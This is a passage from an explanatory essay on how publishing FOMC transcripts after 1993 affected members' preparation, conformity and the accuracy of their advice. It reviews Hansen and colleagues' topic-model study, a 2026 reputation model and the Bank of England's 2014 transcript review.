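Kohn is probably the best single witness. He attended under both rules, first as an official and later as a governor, and he remembers particular changes without claiming that publication ruined the meetings. If he is right, the transcripts should show that members began preparing more for the economic round but kept responding to each other in the policy round.

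## The 2018 study separating better preparation from conformity

If Kohn remembered correctly, the disclosure changed the two main rounds of an FOMC meeting in different ways. Hansen and colleagues looked for such a difference by analysing each round separately, in a study first circulated in 2014 and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. They wanted to know whether members prepared more thoroughly (the discipline effect), whether they held back differing views (the conformity effect), and which change mattered more.

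The 2018 study uses transcripts from 1989 to 1997, about four years on either side of the disclosure. The main analysis covers only the 19 people who were members when the disclosure came, because several governors who joined from 1994 onward were academic economists and might have talked differently regardless of the disclosure. These 19 account for 920 of the period's 1,220 records, each covering one member at one meeting. Following the same people largely removes the effect of membership changes, which complicated the earlier counts of objections.

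### How a topic model works

Some of the measures are simple counts of each member's words, statements, questions and numbers in each round. A statement is one uninterrupted turn at speaking, so "I agree" and a ten-minute speech each count as one. The count of numbers includes numerals such as "99" but not numbers spelled out as words.

To measure what members talked about, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that three computer scientists published in 2003. It treats a topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and a speech as a mixture of topics. Here is an invented model with only two topics and four words:

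| Word | Prices topic | Activity topic |
|---|---|---|
| inflation | 50% | 10% |
| wages | 30% | 0% |
| growth | 20% | 60% |
| orders | 0% | 30% |

Suppose a member spends 75 percent of a speech on prices and 25 percent on activity. The chance that any one word is "inflation" is then 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 40 percent. The same sum gives 30 percent for "growth". In general:

probability of word v in speech d = sum over topics k of β(k, v) · θ(d, k)

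Here β(k, v) is the probability of the word within the topic, and θ(d, k) is the topic's share of the speech.

Researchers have only the words, so the software has to infer both β and θ from them. It first assigns every word to a topic at random. Then it goes through the words repeatedly, usually moving each one to a topic that is already common in the same statement and already includes many uses of that word. Words that tend to occur together end up in the same topic. The researchers name the topics afterwards, so the names don't affect the calculations.

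This method handles ambiguous words better than a fixed word list does. For example, it can count "growth" towards prices when a member is discussing wage growth and towards activity when the subject is output. But like the earlier text measures, it doesn't distinguish a claim from its denial.

Before running the model, the researchers joined phrases such as "labor market" into single terms, removed common words like "the", and reduced related words to a shared root. They also dropped words that were too rare or too common to distinguish one statement from another, which left 8,206 terms. The dropped words included "think", so the topics cannot show the decline in its use that Egesdal and his co-authors found.

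They chose a model with 40 topics because they found it easier to interpret than one with 70, though the larger model fitted the transcripts better. Many of the topics were recognisable subjects, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. A topic about regional conditions took up 8.3 percent of the economic round and only 0.4 percent of the policy round, as one would expect, since the presidents report on their districts in the economic round.

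### From topics to measures of behaviour

A president who describes local business conditions at every meeting reveals little about the interest rate he or she wants. Hansen and colleagues therefore kept only the topics that helped predict objections to Greenspan's proposals. They applied the LASSO, a technique that predicts an outcome from many variables and sets the weights of unhelpful ones to zero, to the 1,205 positions Meade had coded. The result varied slightly from run to run, so they ran it 100 times and kept the topics it selected at least half the time. This left twelve "policy topics" in the economic round and ten in the policy round, making up about a third of the discussion in each.

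They then built several measures from the topics:

- **Narrowness.** They squared each policy topic's share of a member's remarks and added up the results. A speech divided equally among four topics scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. A speech that gives one topic 70 percent and three others 10 percent each scores 0.52.
- **Similarity.** They compared each member's topics with the committee's average in three ways.
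- **Use of data.** They measured the time spent on two topics whose most likely words are ones people use when discussing data.
- **Predicted agreement.** For each member in the policy round, the LASSO gives a probability that the member will not object to Greenspan's proposal. It infers this from the topics, not from whether anyone said "I disagree".

The dot product, one of the three similarity measures, can rise when a speech becomes narrower but no more typical, and this affects the results. It multiplies the share of time a member spends on each topic by the committee's share and adds up the products. Suppose the committee divides its time 50, 30 and 20 percent among three topics. A member with the same shares scores 0.38, but a member who talks only about the most popular topic scores 0.50. The other two measures are highest when the member's shares match the committee's exactly.

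### Average changes after the disclosure

The researchers first compared each member's behaviour before and after November 1993, adjusting for recessions, uncertainty about economic policy, the length of the meeting and the number of members with PhDs. The table gives each change as a percentage of the average before the disclosure. Asterisks mark statistically significant results at the 5 percent level.

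| Measure | Economic round | Policy round |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9%* |
| Statements | −10.0% | −15.7%* |
| Questions | −2.5% | −29.4%* |
| Numbers | +53.2%* | +44.6%* |
| Predicted agreement | Not measured | −1.3% |

In the policy round, members spoke less often but said more, so the average statement became about 54 percent longer. They also asked fewer questions. This fits participants' memories of people reading from scripts but contradicts Kohn's view that the change mainly affected the economic round. Exchange between members declined most in the policy round, where he thought they had kept responding to each other.

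The light editing of transcripts from 1994 on could have contributed to these changes and affected the count of numbers. If staff began typing "2" where earlier typists had written "two", the count would rise without any change in what members said. The share of time spent on the two data topics did not change significantly in either round, which is a reason to doubt that members really used 50% more numbers.

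Hansen and colleagues use these averages to describe the changes, not to prove that transparency caused them. They note that the editing, the business cycle or a wish to present a united front could also explain the changes. They also point out that John Taylor's rule for setting interest rates, published in 1993, may have made discussions more technical at every central bank.

### Comparing newcomers with veterans

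In their main test, they used a difference-in-differences comparison to check whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Following Holmstrom, they assumed that newer members have more reason to care about their reputations.

In an invented example, newcomers use 6 numbers per meeting before the disclosure and 14 after, while veterans go from 10 to 14. The newcomers' count rises by 8 and the veterans' by 4. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new typing convention, cannot explain the difference of 4 between the two increases.

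Instead of dividing members into two groups, the researchers used each member's years in the Federal Reserve, including any years on the staff before joining the committee. Kohn, for example, had worked there for more than 30 years before he became a member in 2002. Their equation is:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + η · FedExp_it + φ · (Trans_t × FedExp_it) + ε_it

- y_it is the measure, such as the count of numbers, for member i at meeting t.
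- α_i captures a member's lasting habits, such as being talkative.
- δ_t captures whatever affected everyone at that meeting, such as the state of the economy.
- FedExp_it is the member's years in the Federal Reserve, and η is the general effect of one more year.
- Trans_t is 1 after the disclosure and 0 before it.
- φ shows how the effect of one more year of experience changed after the disclosure. If φ is negative, the measure rose more, or fell less, for newer members.
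- ε_it is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

Members' experience clustered around two values about 20 years apart, so the researchers reported φ as the difference between two members with a 20-year gap, which they called the rookie effect. For numbers in the economic round, φ is −0.21, so the newer member's count rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more than the veteran's. The average count before the disclosure was 8.32, so the rookie effect is 100 × 4.2 ÷ 8.32, or 50.5 percent. The study's results table gives 48.1 percent, a small discrepancy that rounding alone does not explain.

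A rookie effect compares the change in newcomers with the change in more experienced members, so it does not measure how much newcomers themselves changed. For statements in the policy round, the rookie effect is −34 percent, or 1.6 statements. Members on average made about one fewer statement. Together, these estimates imply that a member with ten years less experience than average made roughly 1.8 fewer statements, and one with ten years more made about 0.2 fewer.

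The percentages also depend on which average the researchers divided by. Their coefficients imply that they divided by about 4.9 statements to get the rookie effect but by 6.3 to get the average change. With the larger figure, the rookie effect for statements would be −26 percent. For numbers in the policy round, the same adjustment would cut the effect from 78 percent to 39 percent. The effects would keep the same direction and statistical significance.

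### What newer members did differently

The next table shows the main rookie effects beside two checks. The placebo test repeats the analysis on meetings from January 1988 to October 1993, as if the disclosure had happened in October 1990. A large effect would suggest that newcomers and veterans were already diverging before the real disclosure. The last column excludes every governor except Greenspan. Asterisks again mark significance at the 5 percent level.

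| Measure | Rookie effect | Placebo, 1990 | Without other governors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic round* | | | |
| Numbers | +48.1%* | +47.5% | +61.4%* |
| Time on data topics | +24.3%* | −17.5% | +17.6% |
| Similarity (dot product) | −7.0%* | +2.9% | −1.4% |
| *Policy round* | | | |
| Statements | −33.7%* | −18.7% | −59.5%* |
| Questions | −52.1%* | −24.3% | −80.9%* |
| Numbers | +77.8%* | −27.4% | +189.0%* |
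| Narrowness | +8.9%* | −4.0% | +9.3%* |
| Predicted agreement | +3.5%* | −0.1% | +4.1%* |

Hansen and colleagues found both effects they were looking for. In the economic round, newer members used more data and their topics became less like their colleagues', as if they had done more research and found new things to say. In the policy round, newer members spoke less often, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and, judging by those topics, were more likely to agree with Greenspan.

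### Testing the evidence for better preparation

The count of numbers is the most striking sign of preparation, but the placebo effect is almost as large. Newer members' count rose by 3.2 more than veterans' after the imaginary disclosure of 1990, compared with 4.2 after the real one. The placebo result is not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to noise. They note that time on data topics in the economic round and the count of numbers in the policy round both moved the opposite way in the placebo test. When they added the other members who served in those years to make the test more precise, the effect was still 38 percent and still not significant.

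Their explanation is reasonable, but the placebo estimate is too imprecise to show whether it is right. There could have been no earlier trend, or one large enough to account for the whole result.

Time spent on data topics is better evidence in this respect, since newer members spent relatively less time on them after 1990. The effect was 24 percent with 40 topics and 30 percent with 70, but it depends on the run of the software. In a different run of the 40-topic model, one whose fit varied less, the effect was 0.2 percent.

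Citing more figures is also an imperfect sign of knowing more. A new member who wants to look expert can ask the staff for statistics and read them out, which takes some preparation but may not improve the member's judgment about interest rates.

### Testing the evidence for conformity

The decline in newer members' participation is the most consistent result for the policy round. The effect on statements stayed negative and statistically significant in every check the researchers reported, ranging from −30 to −60 percent. The placebo effects for statements and questions are also negative, but they are about half as large and not significant. However, a member can speak less often and still disagree, for example by reading out one long prepared objection and asking no questions.

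Predicted agreement is a more direct measure of conformity, but the evidence from it is weaker. Average predicted agreement fell by 1 percentage point, which was not significant, so the study does not show that agreement rose across the committee as a whole. The rookie effect of 3.5 percent amounts to about 3 percentage points. Together, these estimates imply that agreement rose by about half a point among newer members and fell by about 2.5 points among veterans. These rough figures suggest that the gap may come more from falling agreement among veterans than from rising agreement among newer members.

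The study also found no clear rookie effect in actual objections. When the researchers put Meade's original record of who objected into the same equation, newer members did object relatively less, but the result was not significant. They argue that their measure, predicted agreement, can detect subtle shifts that a record of objections would miss. They may be right, because objections were rare and only 19 people contributed data. But predicted agreement is estimated from the topics a member discussed, while Meade read what each member said about the proposal. When the two differ, her coding is the better guide to what members said, even though it is less sensitive.

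Two modeling choices could also distort predicted agreement. The researchers fitted the LASSO to both periods together, so its predictions could mislead if the relationship between topics and objections changed in 1993. They also assigned Greenspan's own topics to members who said too little for the topic model to classify, nearly always because they were just endorsing his proposal. If one-line endorsements became rarer, as Kohn recalled, the measure could have shifted for that reason alone.

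The rookie effect on agreement also depends on the number of topics. With 70 topics, it falls from 3.5 to 1.3 percent and is no longer significant. The study describes the size of the effect as similar, but 1.3 is little more than a third of 3.5.

Other checks support the original result. The placebo effect on agreement is almost zero. The rookie effect stays at 3.5 percent when the researchers shorten the period to six years. It rises to 4.9 percent when they leave out July 1993 to July 1994, when members could not yet be sure that the Fed would publish their own words. It falls to 2.6 percent and is only marginally significant when the researchers exclude each member's first few meetings.

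The evidence is weakest for the claim that newer members began to talk more like their colleagues in the policy round. Of the three similarity measures, only the dot product rises significantly, by 5.5 percent. The other two rise by about 1 percent or less. Newer members' remarks also became narrower, so the flaw in the dot product could explain the difference.

### Other explanations the authors checked

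To check whether Greenspan's private talks with governors could explain these results, Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the other governors. Most effects in the policy round became stronger, so the talks are unlikely to have caused the difference between newer and longer-serving members. This doesn't rule out that governors had pre-meetings, because this version of the analysis mainly compares presidents with each other.

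The stronger results for presidents are surprising, since presidents generally told Schonhardt-Bailey that publication had done no harm. The researchers suggest that presidents may care more about their reputations because they answer to their own banks' directors and probably face scrutiny from Congress. They also quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, who said that a young president with a career and a family to think about "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

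According to David Lindsey's history, Boehne, Melzer, Mullins and Angell learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993. Excluding these four raises the rookie effect on agreement to 5.6 percent and lowers the effect on the use of numbers in the economic round to 38 percent, and both effects remain significant.

The researchers also added back the members who had joined or left during the period, and the results hardly changed. They then dropped meetings that followed a conference call about monetary policy, because members might already have discussed the issues on the call. There were 16 such calls before the disclosure and only 5 after it. Some effects became less significant, including the one on questions, but none of the main results changed direction.

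None of these checks can rule out another change that affected newer members more than veterans for reasons other than reputation. For example, newer members may have adopted the more technical style of the 1990s faster than people who had spent decades at the Fed. The February 1994 decision to announce rate changes immediately may also have made newer members especially reluctant to disagree with their colleagues.

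### The influence score

Better preparation should make a member's remarks more useful to colleagues, while conformity should make them less so. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics that newer members had raised. Their method resembles ranking scientific papers by citations, with citations from influential papers counting for more.

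They calculated the score in two versions. The within-meeting version compares each member's topics in the economic round with everyone's topics in the policy round. The across-meeting version compares the policy round of one meeting with that of the next, because Meyer and others had said that an argument often took more than one meeting to work.

The calculation starts by measuring how closely each member's later topics resemble every member's earlier ones, then converting the results into shares that add up to 100 percent. Here is an invented committee of three:

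| Later speaker | Resemblance to Ann | Resemblance to Ben | Resemblance to the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Ben | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The chair | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The software then finds a score for each person that equals the sum of the shares in that person's column, with each share multiplied by the later speaker's own score. In this example the scores are 0.4 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben and 0.4 for the chair. Ann's score, for instance, is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.4. Her influence on the chair alone is her score multiplied by her share of the chair's topics, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while Ben's is 0.02.

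After the disclosure, newer members' scores rose relative to veterans'. The ranges below cover the three similarity measures:

| Influence | Rookie effect | Placebo, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a meeting, on the committee | 1.8% to 6.7% | 2.4% to 7.8% |
| Within a meeting, on Greenspan | 2.1% to 8.3% | 4.9% to 15.4% |
| Across meetings, on the committee | 0.8% to 5.5% | −1.1% to 0.3% |
| Across meetings, on Greenspan | 1.6% to 12.4% | −1.9% to 3.9% |

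The researchers concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, and probably stronger. They gave special weight to the results for Greenspan, because the committee rarely if ever adopted a policy he did not favour.

### Does the score measure influence?

The within-meeting results support that conclusion only weakly, because the placebo effects are at least as large as the real ones. The placebo effects are not statistically significant, but newer members' scores may already have been rising before the disclosure. The across-meeting results pass the placebo test more convincingly, so the conclusion depends mostly on them.

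But conformity itself could raise the across-meeting score. The committee's topics change slowly, so a member who sticks to whatever everyone else is talking about will also resemble the next meeting's discussion, and that resemblance will be counted as influence. The study's results fit this explanation. In the policy round, newer members' similarity to the committee and their influence across meetings both rose by 5.5 percent on the dot-product measure. Both effects were much smaller on the other two measures. With 70 topics, or with the shorter six-year period, only the dot-product version of the across-meeting result remains significant.

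A more basic problem is that the researchers' measure of influence probably captures how typical a member's topics were more than how much that member influenced the committee. After they adjusted for differences between meetings, Greenspan and Jerry Jordan tied for the lowest across-meeting influence of everyone who served during Greenspan's tenure. Yet the committee adopted Greenspan's proposed rate at every meeting in Meade's 2002 study.

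Even a perfect measure of influence would not show that newer members gave good advice. If a newcomer raises a mistaken worry about inflation and everyone spends the next meeting discussing it, the newcomer has been influential, but the committee may be worse off. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their finding alone does not imply monetary policy improved after 1993. They say only that transparency changed the information members worked with, though the influence score is weak evidence even for that.

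### Later checks on the topic model

No one appears to have independently re-estimated the rookie effects, but economists have examined the method behind them, latent Dirichlet allocation. In *Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis*, Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024) proved that more than one set of topics can usually fit the same text equally well. Adding more text does not necessarily solve the problem.

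Suppose, for example, that 65 percent of the words in a speech are "inflation" and 35 percent are "jobs". In one model, the first topic is 80 percent "inflation" and 20 percent "jobs", the second topic is the reverse, and the speech divides 75 to 25 between them. In another model, each topic contains only one of the words, and the speech divides 65 to 35. Both models predict the same mix of words, but the narrowness score is 0.63 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Which model the software selects depends partly on assumptions researchers make before looking at the text.

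Ke and colleagues then measured how much such assumptions could affect the finding that discussion became narrower after the disclosure. The standard method gave a 31 percent increase in average narrowness. Other assumptions that fit the transcripts equally well gave increases of 23 to 32 percent, or 19 to 35 percent after allowing for statistical uncertainty, so the direction of the change is secure. Their estimate simply compares averages before and after October 1993, which may be why it is so much larger than the 2.6 percent that Hansen and colleagues reported for the policy round. Some other measures were less robust, and the main result does not cover the rookie effects, predicted agreement or the influence score.

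Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by assuming that every topic has at least one "anchor word" that occurs in no other topic. *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* (2025) tested this assumption on two sets of Federal Reserve discussions and rejected it for one of them, so the assumption can't be relied on for FOMC transcripts.

### Did the remaining disagreement become more useful?

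Economists still differ on which effect to emphasise. Calomiris (2019) accepted that disclosure encouraged members to inform themselves better, but stressed that the 2018 study also confirmed earlier findings of greater conformity.

Ortiz and Rodrigo agree that discipline outweighed conformity, based on a different kind of evidence. They used an index of disagreement that Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang had calculated from both the transcripts and the published records. In the transcripts, the index fell from an average of 0.43 before the disclosure to 0.24 after it. The fall in recorded disagreement was therefore not just a result of how the staff wrote the minutes. But the index had been declining since the early 1980s, so the difference between the averages overstates the change in 1993.

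They then tested whether disagreement predicted economic growth. Before the disclosure, more disagreement in the transcripts was associated with slightly slower growth over the following year (correlation −0.28), and afterwards with slightly faster growth (0.18). When they controlled for current growth and financial conditions, the earlier relationship disappeared and a weak positive one remained after 1993. They concluded that members disagreed less after the disclosure but that their disagreements were no less informative.

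This test has an advantage over the influence score because it compares the discussion with what happened in the economy, not with what colleagues said next. But its results are too imprecise to show an improvement. The statistical tests detected no reliable change in the relationship between disagreement and growth. The index also measures only the committee's overall disagreement, not whether the members who disagreed were right.

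## Whether recommendations became more accurate: a 2026 model of the committee

The studies so far measure how members spoke, not whether their advice improved. A member who stops objecting to the chair may have dropped a good objection or a bad one. To judge the advice, researchers would need to know which interest rate was right at each meeting. Later inflation and unemployment give some indication, but they also depend on the rate the committee chose and on events nobody could have foreseen.

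Iaryczower and colleagues address this problem by making assumptions about how members decide. They describe the committee as a mathematical game, find the version that best fits members' recommendations, and use it to estimate how often those recommendations were correct. Their data cover 347 meetings, 102 members and 5,570 recommendations between 1970 and 2008. In discussion, 22 percent of recommendations differed from the committee's final decision, compared with 7 percent of formal votes.

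### How the model works

At each meeting, the economy is either in a "boom", when the right policy is the higher of two interest rates, or in a "recession", when it is the lower one. Each member has an estimated chance of about one half of being an expert, who always sees the true state and recommends the right rate. The other members have only imperfect evidence about the state.

These non-experts differ in the quality of their evidence, their concern for their reputation, and their policy leanings. Hawkish members worry more about inflation, so they recommend the higher rate even when a boom is fairly unlikely. Dovish members worry more about unemployment and want stronger evidence of a boom before recommending that rate. Outsiders know each member's leaning, but not who is an expert.

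A non-expert recommends the higher rate if:

estimated chance of a boom ≥ π + Δ × G

Here π is the member's leaning, which is 0.5 for an unbiased member, lower for a hawk and higher for a dove. Δ is how much the member cares about looking like an expert. G is how much the member's reputation would gain from recommending the lower rate instead of the higher one, and it is negative if recommending the higher rate would be better for their reputation.

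G depends on what outsiders can see. Under secrecy, they see only the committee's decision, so a recommendation affects a member's reputation only if it tips the majority. Under transparency, they see every recommendation and treat the other members' recommendations as evidence of which state the economy was in.

### Hiding a known leaning

Suppose that booms and recessions are equally likely, and that everyone knows a certain member is hawkish, with π = 0.3. The member has a 50 percent chance of being an expert, and otherwise sees one of three kinds of evidence:

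| Evidence | Chance of seeing it in a boom | Chance of seeing it in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 10% |
| Mixed | 20% | 40% |
| Weak | 10% | 50% |

When the evidence is mixed, the chance of a boom is one in three. An unbiased member would then recommend the lower rate, but this member prefers the higher one because the chance is above their 30 percent threshold.

If outsiders can see the recommendation, they use it to judge whether the member is an expert. They expect a non-expert with this leaning to recommend the higher rate 70 percent of the time, and an expert to do so only 50 percent of the time. Their estimate that the member is an expert therefore falls to 42 percent after a recommendation for the higher rate and rises to 63 percent after one for the lower rate. When the evidence is mixed, the member can look more expert by going against the known leaning, which Iaryczower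 and colleagues call mimicking.

Outsiders will come to expect members to recommend the higher rate for the sake of reputation, which limits how often members do so. A member who cared about almost nothing but reputation would recommend the higher rate in about a third of the mixed cases, and so in half of all meetings, as often as an expert would.

| The non-expert's behaviour | Right in booms | Right in recessions | Right overall |
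|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the leaning | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Hides the leaning | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Concern for reputation has improved the advice in this example, although someone who mainly fears inflation might prefer the first row.

Concern for reputation can also push members away from the recommendation outsiders expect, which economists call anti-pandering. If recessions are more common than booms, an unsure non-expert will usually recommend the lower rate, so recommending the higher rate makes a member look expert. Recommending a change had a similar effect in the earlier example of members who know that they are guessing.

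### How the 1993 change separates preferences from reputation

A member's behaviour under one disclosure rule cannot show how much they care about reputation. Someone who recommends the higher rate whenever the chance of a boom exceeds 33 percent may be a mild hawk who ignores reputation, or a stronger hawk who holds back out of concern for it.

The 1993 disclosure helps separate members' preferences from the reward for looking expert, because it changed the reward but presumably left the preferences alone. Suppose the hawkish member's threshold is 30 percent under secrecy. G is then close to zero, so the member's leaning must also be 30 percent. Suppose that after the disclosure the same member recommends the higher rate in half of the mixed cases, which means the threshold has risen to 33.3 percent. Outsiders' estimate would then be about 48 percent after a higher-rate recommendation and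 53 percent after a lower-rate one, so G is 0.05. This gives 0.333 = 0.30 + Δ × 0.05, so Δ is about 0.67.

The researchers cannot observe members' thresholds, so they infer them from how often each member makes each of the two kinds of mistake. A member who often recommends the higher rate in recessions but rarely recommends the lower rate in booms must have a low threshold.

They also model each member's leaning as depending on traits such as career background and Reserve Bank, rather than estimating it separately for each member, and largely compare similar members in different years. If a Reserve Bank happened to choose less hawkish presidents after 1993, the change could look in the model like presidents hiding their leanings.

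### What the researchers found

Before using the full model, Iaryczower and colleagues compared governors with presidents before and after the disclosure, adjusting for staff forecasts and members' backgrounds. They counted a disagreement if a member wanted a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's proposal.

| Change after the disclosure | Governors | Presidents |
|---|---|---|
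| Share of recommendations that disagreed with the chair | −9.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Recommended rate relative to the rate adopted | +0.05 points | −0.02 points |

The differences between the two groups are statistically significant, but the rise in governors' recommended rates is not significant by itself. Governors disagreed 29 percent of the time before the disclosure. Presidents have usually wanted higher rates than governors, so the second row means the two groups moved closer together.

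In the full model, this comes mostly from mimicking. Under secrecy, members' leanings affected their recommendations almost as much as if they had not cared about reputation. Under transparency, hawks became more dovish and doves more hawkish. There was also some anti-pandering towards higher rates, especially among presidents, but it was usually weaker than mimicking.

In the model, transparency makes correct recommendations more likely in recessions and less likely in booms. Recessions are more common in the model, and overall accuracy is higher with transparency throughout the period. Iaryczower and colleagues show these results in charts and give no single figure for the gain, but it cannot be very large because the charts put overall accuracy between roughly 80 and 95 percent. The model also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, whereas someone who cares mostly about preventing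 inflation in booms should prefer secrecy.

The model also separates agreement with the chair that comes from having similar evidence from agreement meant to protect a member's reputation. The researchers call the second kind strategic conformity. It was close to zero under secrecy. Under transparency it rose for governors and fell below zero for presidents, so concern for reputation made presidents agree with the chair less. On average, transparency raised governors' agreement with the chair by 4.3 percentage points relative to presidents'. The effect varied widely, and in about a tenth of meetings it was reversed.

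Presidents also paid more attention to their own regions. After the disclosure, each extra percentage point of regional unemployment relative to the national rate lowered a president's recommended interest rate by about 0.05 points and the chance of disagreeing with the chair by about 5 points. Regional unemployment had no clear effect before the disclosure. In a simulation, increasing regional differences by half led members to make more mistakes under transparency but not under secrecy.

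### What counts as correct

The model infers whether the economy was in a boom or a recession from the staff's forecasts, other conditions before the meeting, and the members' own recommendations. It does not use what happened to inflation or unemployment afterwards. Official recessions covered only a small part of these years, so a "recession" in the model means a meeting at which the lower rate seems to have been right.

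Agreement can therefore inflate the model's estimate of accuracy. Two members who judge independently and are each right 70 percent of the time will agree at 58 percent of meetings. If the second member starts copying the first at half of the meetings, they will agree 79 percent of the time, though each is still right only 70 percent of the time. Under a model that assumes independent judgement, both would have to be right 88 percent of the time to agree that often.

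The 2026 model by Iaryczower and colleagues allows reputation to make members agree, but it assumes that each member decides without hearing the others. One of those colleagues, López-Moctezuma, had earlier built a model in which members speak in turn and weigh their own evidence against earlier recommendations, which is closer to a real FOMC meeting (*Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making*, 2018). If governors settled their differences in private before the meeting, the 2026 model could also wrongly count their united position as several accurate judgements.

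The claim that imitating experts improves advice also depends on what outsiders think an expert looks like. In the model, experts have no leaning and are always right, so imitating them makes a member more balanced. If outsiders believed that competent central bankers are tough on inflation, members would act tough on inflation instead, and their advice could get worse.

### Two states and two very different periods

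Reducing every decision to a choice between two rates loses a lot of detail, because a member who wants a large increase counts the same as one who wants a small increase. When the staff offered more than two options, the researchers counted members as hawkish if they supported a rate at or above the middle option.

The model correctly predicts 69 percent of recommendations, and it fits significantly better than a version in which members ignore reputation. Guessing that each member agreed with the final decision would be right about 78 percent of the time, but that guess requires knowing the decision.

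The model also compares regimes with very different economic conditions. The staff's inflation forecasts averaged 5.7 percent under Burns and 5.8 percent under Volcker, but 2.4 percent under Greenspan. To calculate how Volcker's committee would have behaved under transparency, the model has to extrapolate from much calmer years. The result for booms depends heavily on such calculations. By the model's estimates, members made fewer mistakes in booms after the disclosure, but would have made fewer still under secrecy.

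The "secret" period also includes the Memorandum years before 1976, which were not really secret. The main model also leaves out formal votes, which the public could always see. In an appendix, the researchers add votes and a cost of dissenting, and again find that reputation generally had little effect on accuracy before 1993. This is only a partial check, because they take the members' leanings and concern for reputation from the main model.

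### No room for better preparation

The model assumes that the disclosure rule does not affect the quality of a member's evidence. Iaryczower and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that members have large staffs to inform them, so their own effort matters less. But the model therefore leaves out the discipline effect, the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues claimed for transparency.

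If members did prepare more after 1993, transparency may have improved their advice by more than the model's estimate. Leaving preparation out of the model could also distort its other estimates. Better-informed members make fewer mistakes even if they do nothing to hide their leanings, so the estimated effect of mimicking might include some of the benefit of preparation.

### Did governors or presidents respond more?

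Most of Hansen and colleagues' policy-round results were stronger among presidents, so they suggested that presidents may care more about their reputations than governors do. In the 2026 model, however, the typical governor cares more than the typical president, though the two groups overlap.

The findings conflict less than these interpretations do. Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with longer-serving ones, while Iaryczower and colleagues compared governors with presidents. Newer presidents could have become more cautious while presidents as a group changed little. The two studies also agree on an important point, since newer members care more about their reputations in the 2026 model, as Hansen and colleagues had to assume.

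The model's treatment of regional news is a reason for caution about its results on presidents. In the model, regional unemployment affects what a president's local audience expects but carries no information about the national economy, so following regional conditions counts as a distortion. Yet Iaryczower and colleagues note that presidents' local reports can reveal a trend before it appears in national statistics, so some of the "errors" that transparency caused may have been useful warnings.

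### Are the leanings biases or beliefs?

Other recent studies raise a more basic doubt about mimicking, because many members who look biased may simply have a different view of how the economy works. In the model, hiding a leaning usually makes the advice more balanced because the leaning is a preference.

Howes and colleagues found this in the records from 1966 to 1990. On average, 18 percent of participants wanted a rate at least a quarter of a point away from the committee's choice, far more than dissented. Hawks preferred rates about 0.2 percentage points higher than doves did, but roughly half of this gap disappeared after accounting for the reasons they gave about inflation and output. Doves tended to think interest rates have a larger effect on output, while hawks tended to think they have a larger effect on prices.

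Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Policy by Committee*, using a language model to extract members' arguments from the transcripts of 1976 to 2019. Members cited public sources in 82 percent of their arguments, and 78 percent of their disagreement came from interpreting the same topics differently. For example, a member who thinks inflation is very sensitive to unemployment will predict more inflation than colleagues when unemployment is low and less when it is high, and so can look like a hawk in one year and a dove in another.

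If members hide views of this kind, the committee loses an opinion that might be right. In Laarits and colleagues' theoretical model, a committee can do better than its best member if its members understand the economy in different ways and are willing to consider each other's views. But some stubbornness helps, because it keeps the committee from overreacting to the latest data. Pressure to look balanced could therefore be harmful even if it makes each member seem less biased.

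Laarits and colleagues also measure accuracy more directly, by comparing members' forecasts with what happened before the next meeting. Members whose forecasts had fitted recent data one standard deviation better were 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to dissent, where the average dissent rate was 6.9 percent. Their views also had somewhat more influence on the decision. This suggests that the committee listens to members who have recently been right, but it doesn't show that transparency made members right more often. Comparing forecasts before and after 1993 would be hard, because Howes and colleagues had no individual members' forecasts for 1966 to 1990.

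*GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare transcripts of the committee's meetings with the public statements issued afterward, and found more dissent in the transcripts. The comparison does not show whether the people who disagreed were right.

Ortiz and Rodrigo come closer to testing this, because they compare disagreement in the minutes with later economic growth. Growth over the following year tended to be higher than public data implied when members disagreed more than their votes revealed, and lower when they disagreed less. Their measure starts in 1994, after the disclosure, so the disagreement that remained still seems to have contained useful information. But the evidence is fragile. The 70 forecasts overlap so much that they amount to about 20 independent observations, and the improvement in the forecasts almost vanishes when the statistical method shrinks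 the disagreement score as strongly as the other data.

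## How central banks changed their records from 2014 to 2026

The Bank of England made the most direct use of the FOMC evidence. At a hearing in March 2014, Andrew Tyrie, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the Bank did not publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings as the Fed did. The Bank confirmed that it taped these meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). Staff erased the tapes after using them to check the minutes, according to the Bank's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings*.

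The Bank of England hired Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, to advise on whether to keep and publish transcripts. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) noted that the hearing closely resembled the one in 1993. He listened to recordings of MPC meetings and interviewed everyone who had served on the committee since 2007.

### What Warsh took from the FOMC studies

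Warsh concluded that publishing transcripts had contributed to weaker debate and more prepared speeches at the FOMC, along with other factors such as members' growing deference to the chairman. He accepted the finding of Hansen and colleagues that disclosure increased both preparation and conformity, and adopted their suggestion that committees look for ways to increase preparation while reducing conformity.

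He doubted the researchers' assumption that newcomers feel these pressures much more than veterans do. In his experience, new members soon became as comfortable and influential as they would ever be. The study gives him some support, since its estimate for agreement with Greenspan shrank when the researchers left out each member's first few meetings.

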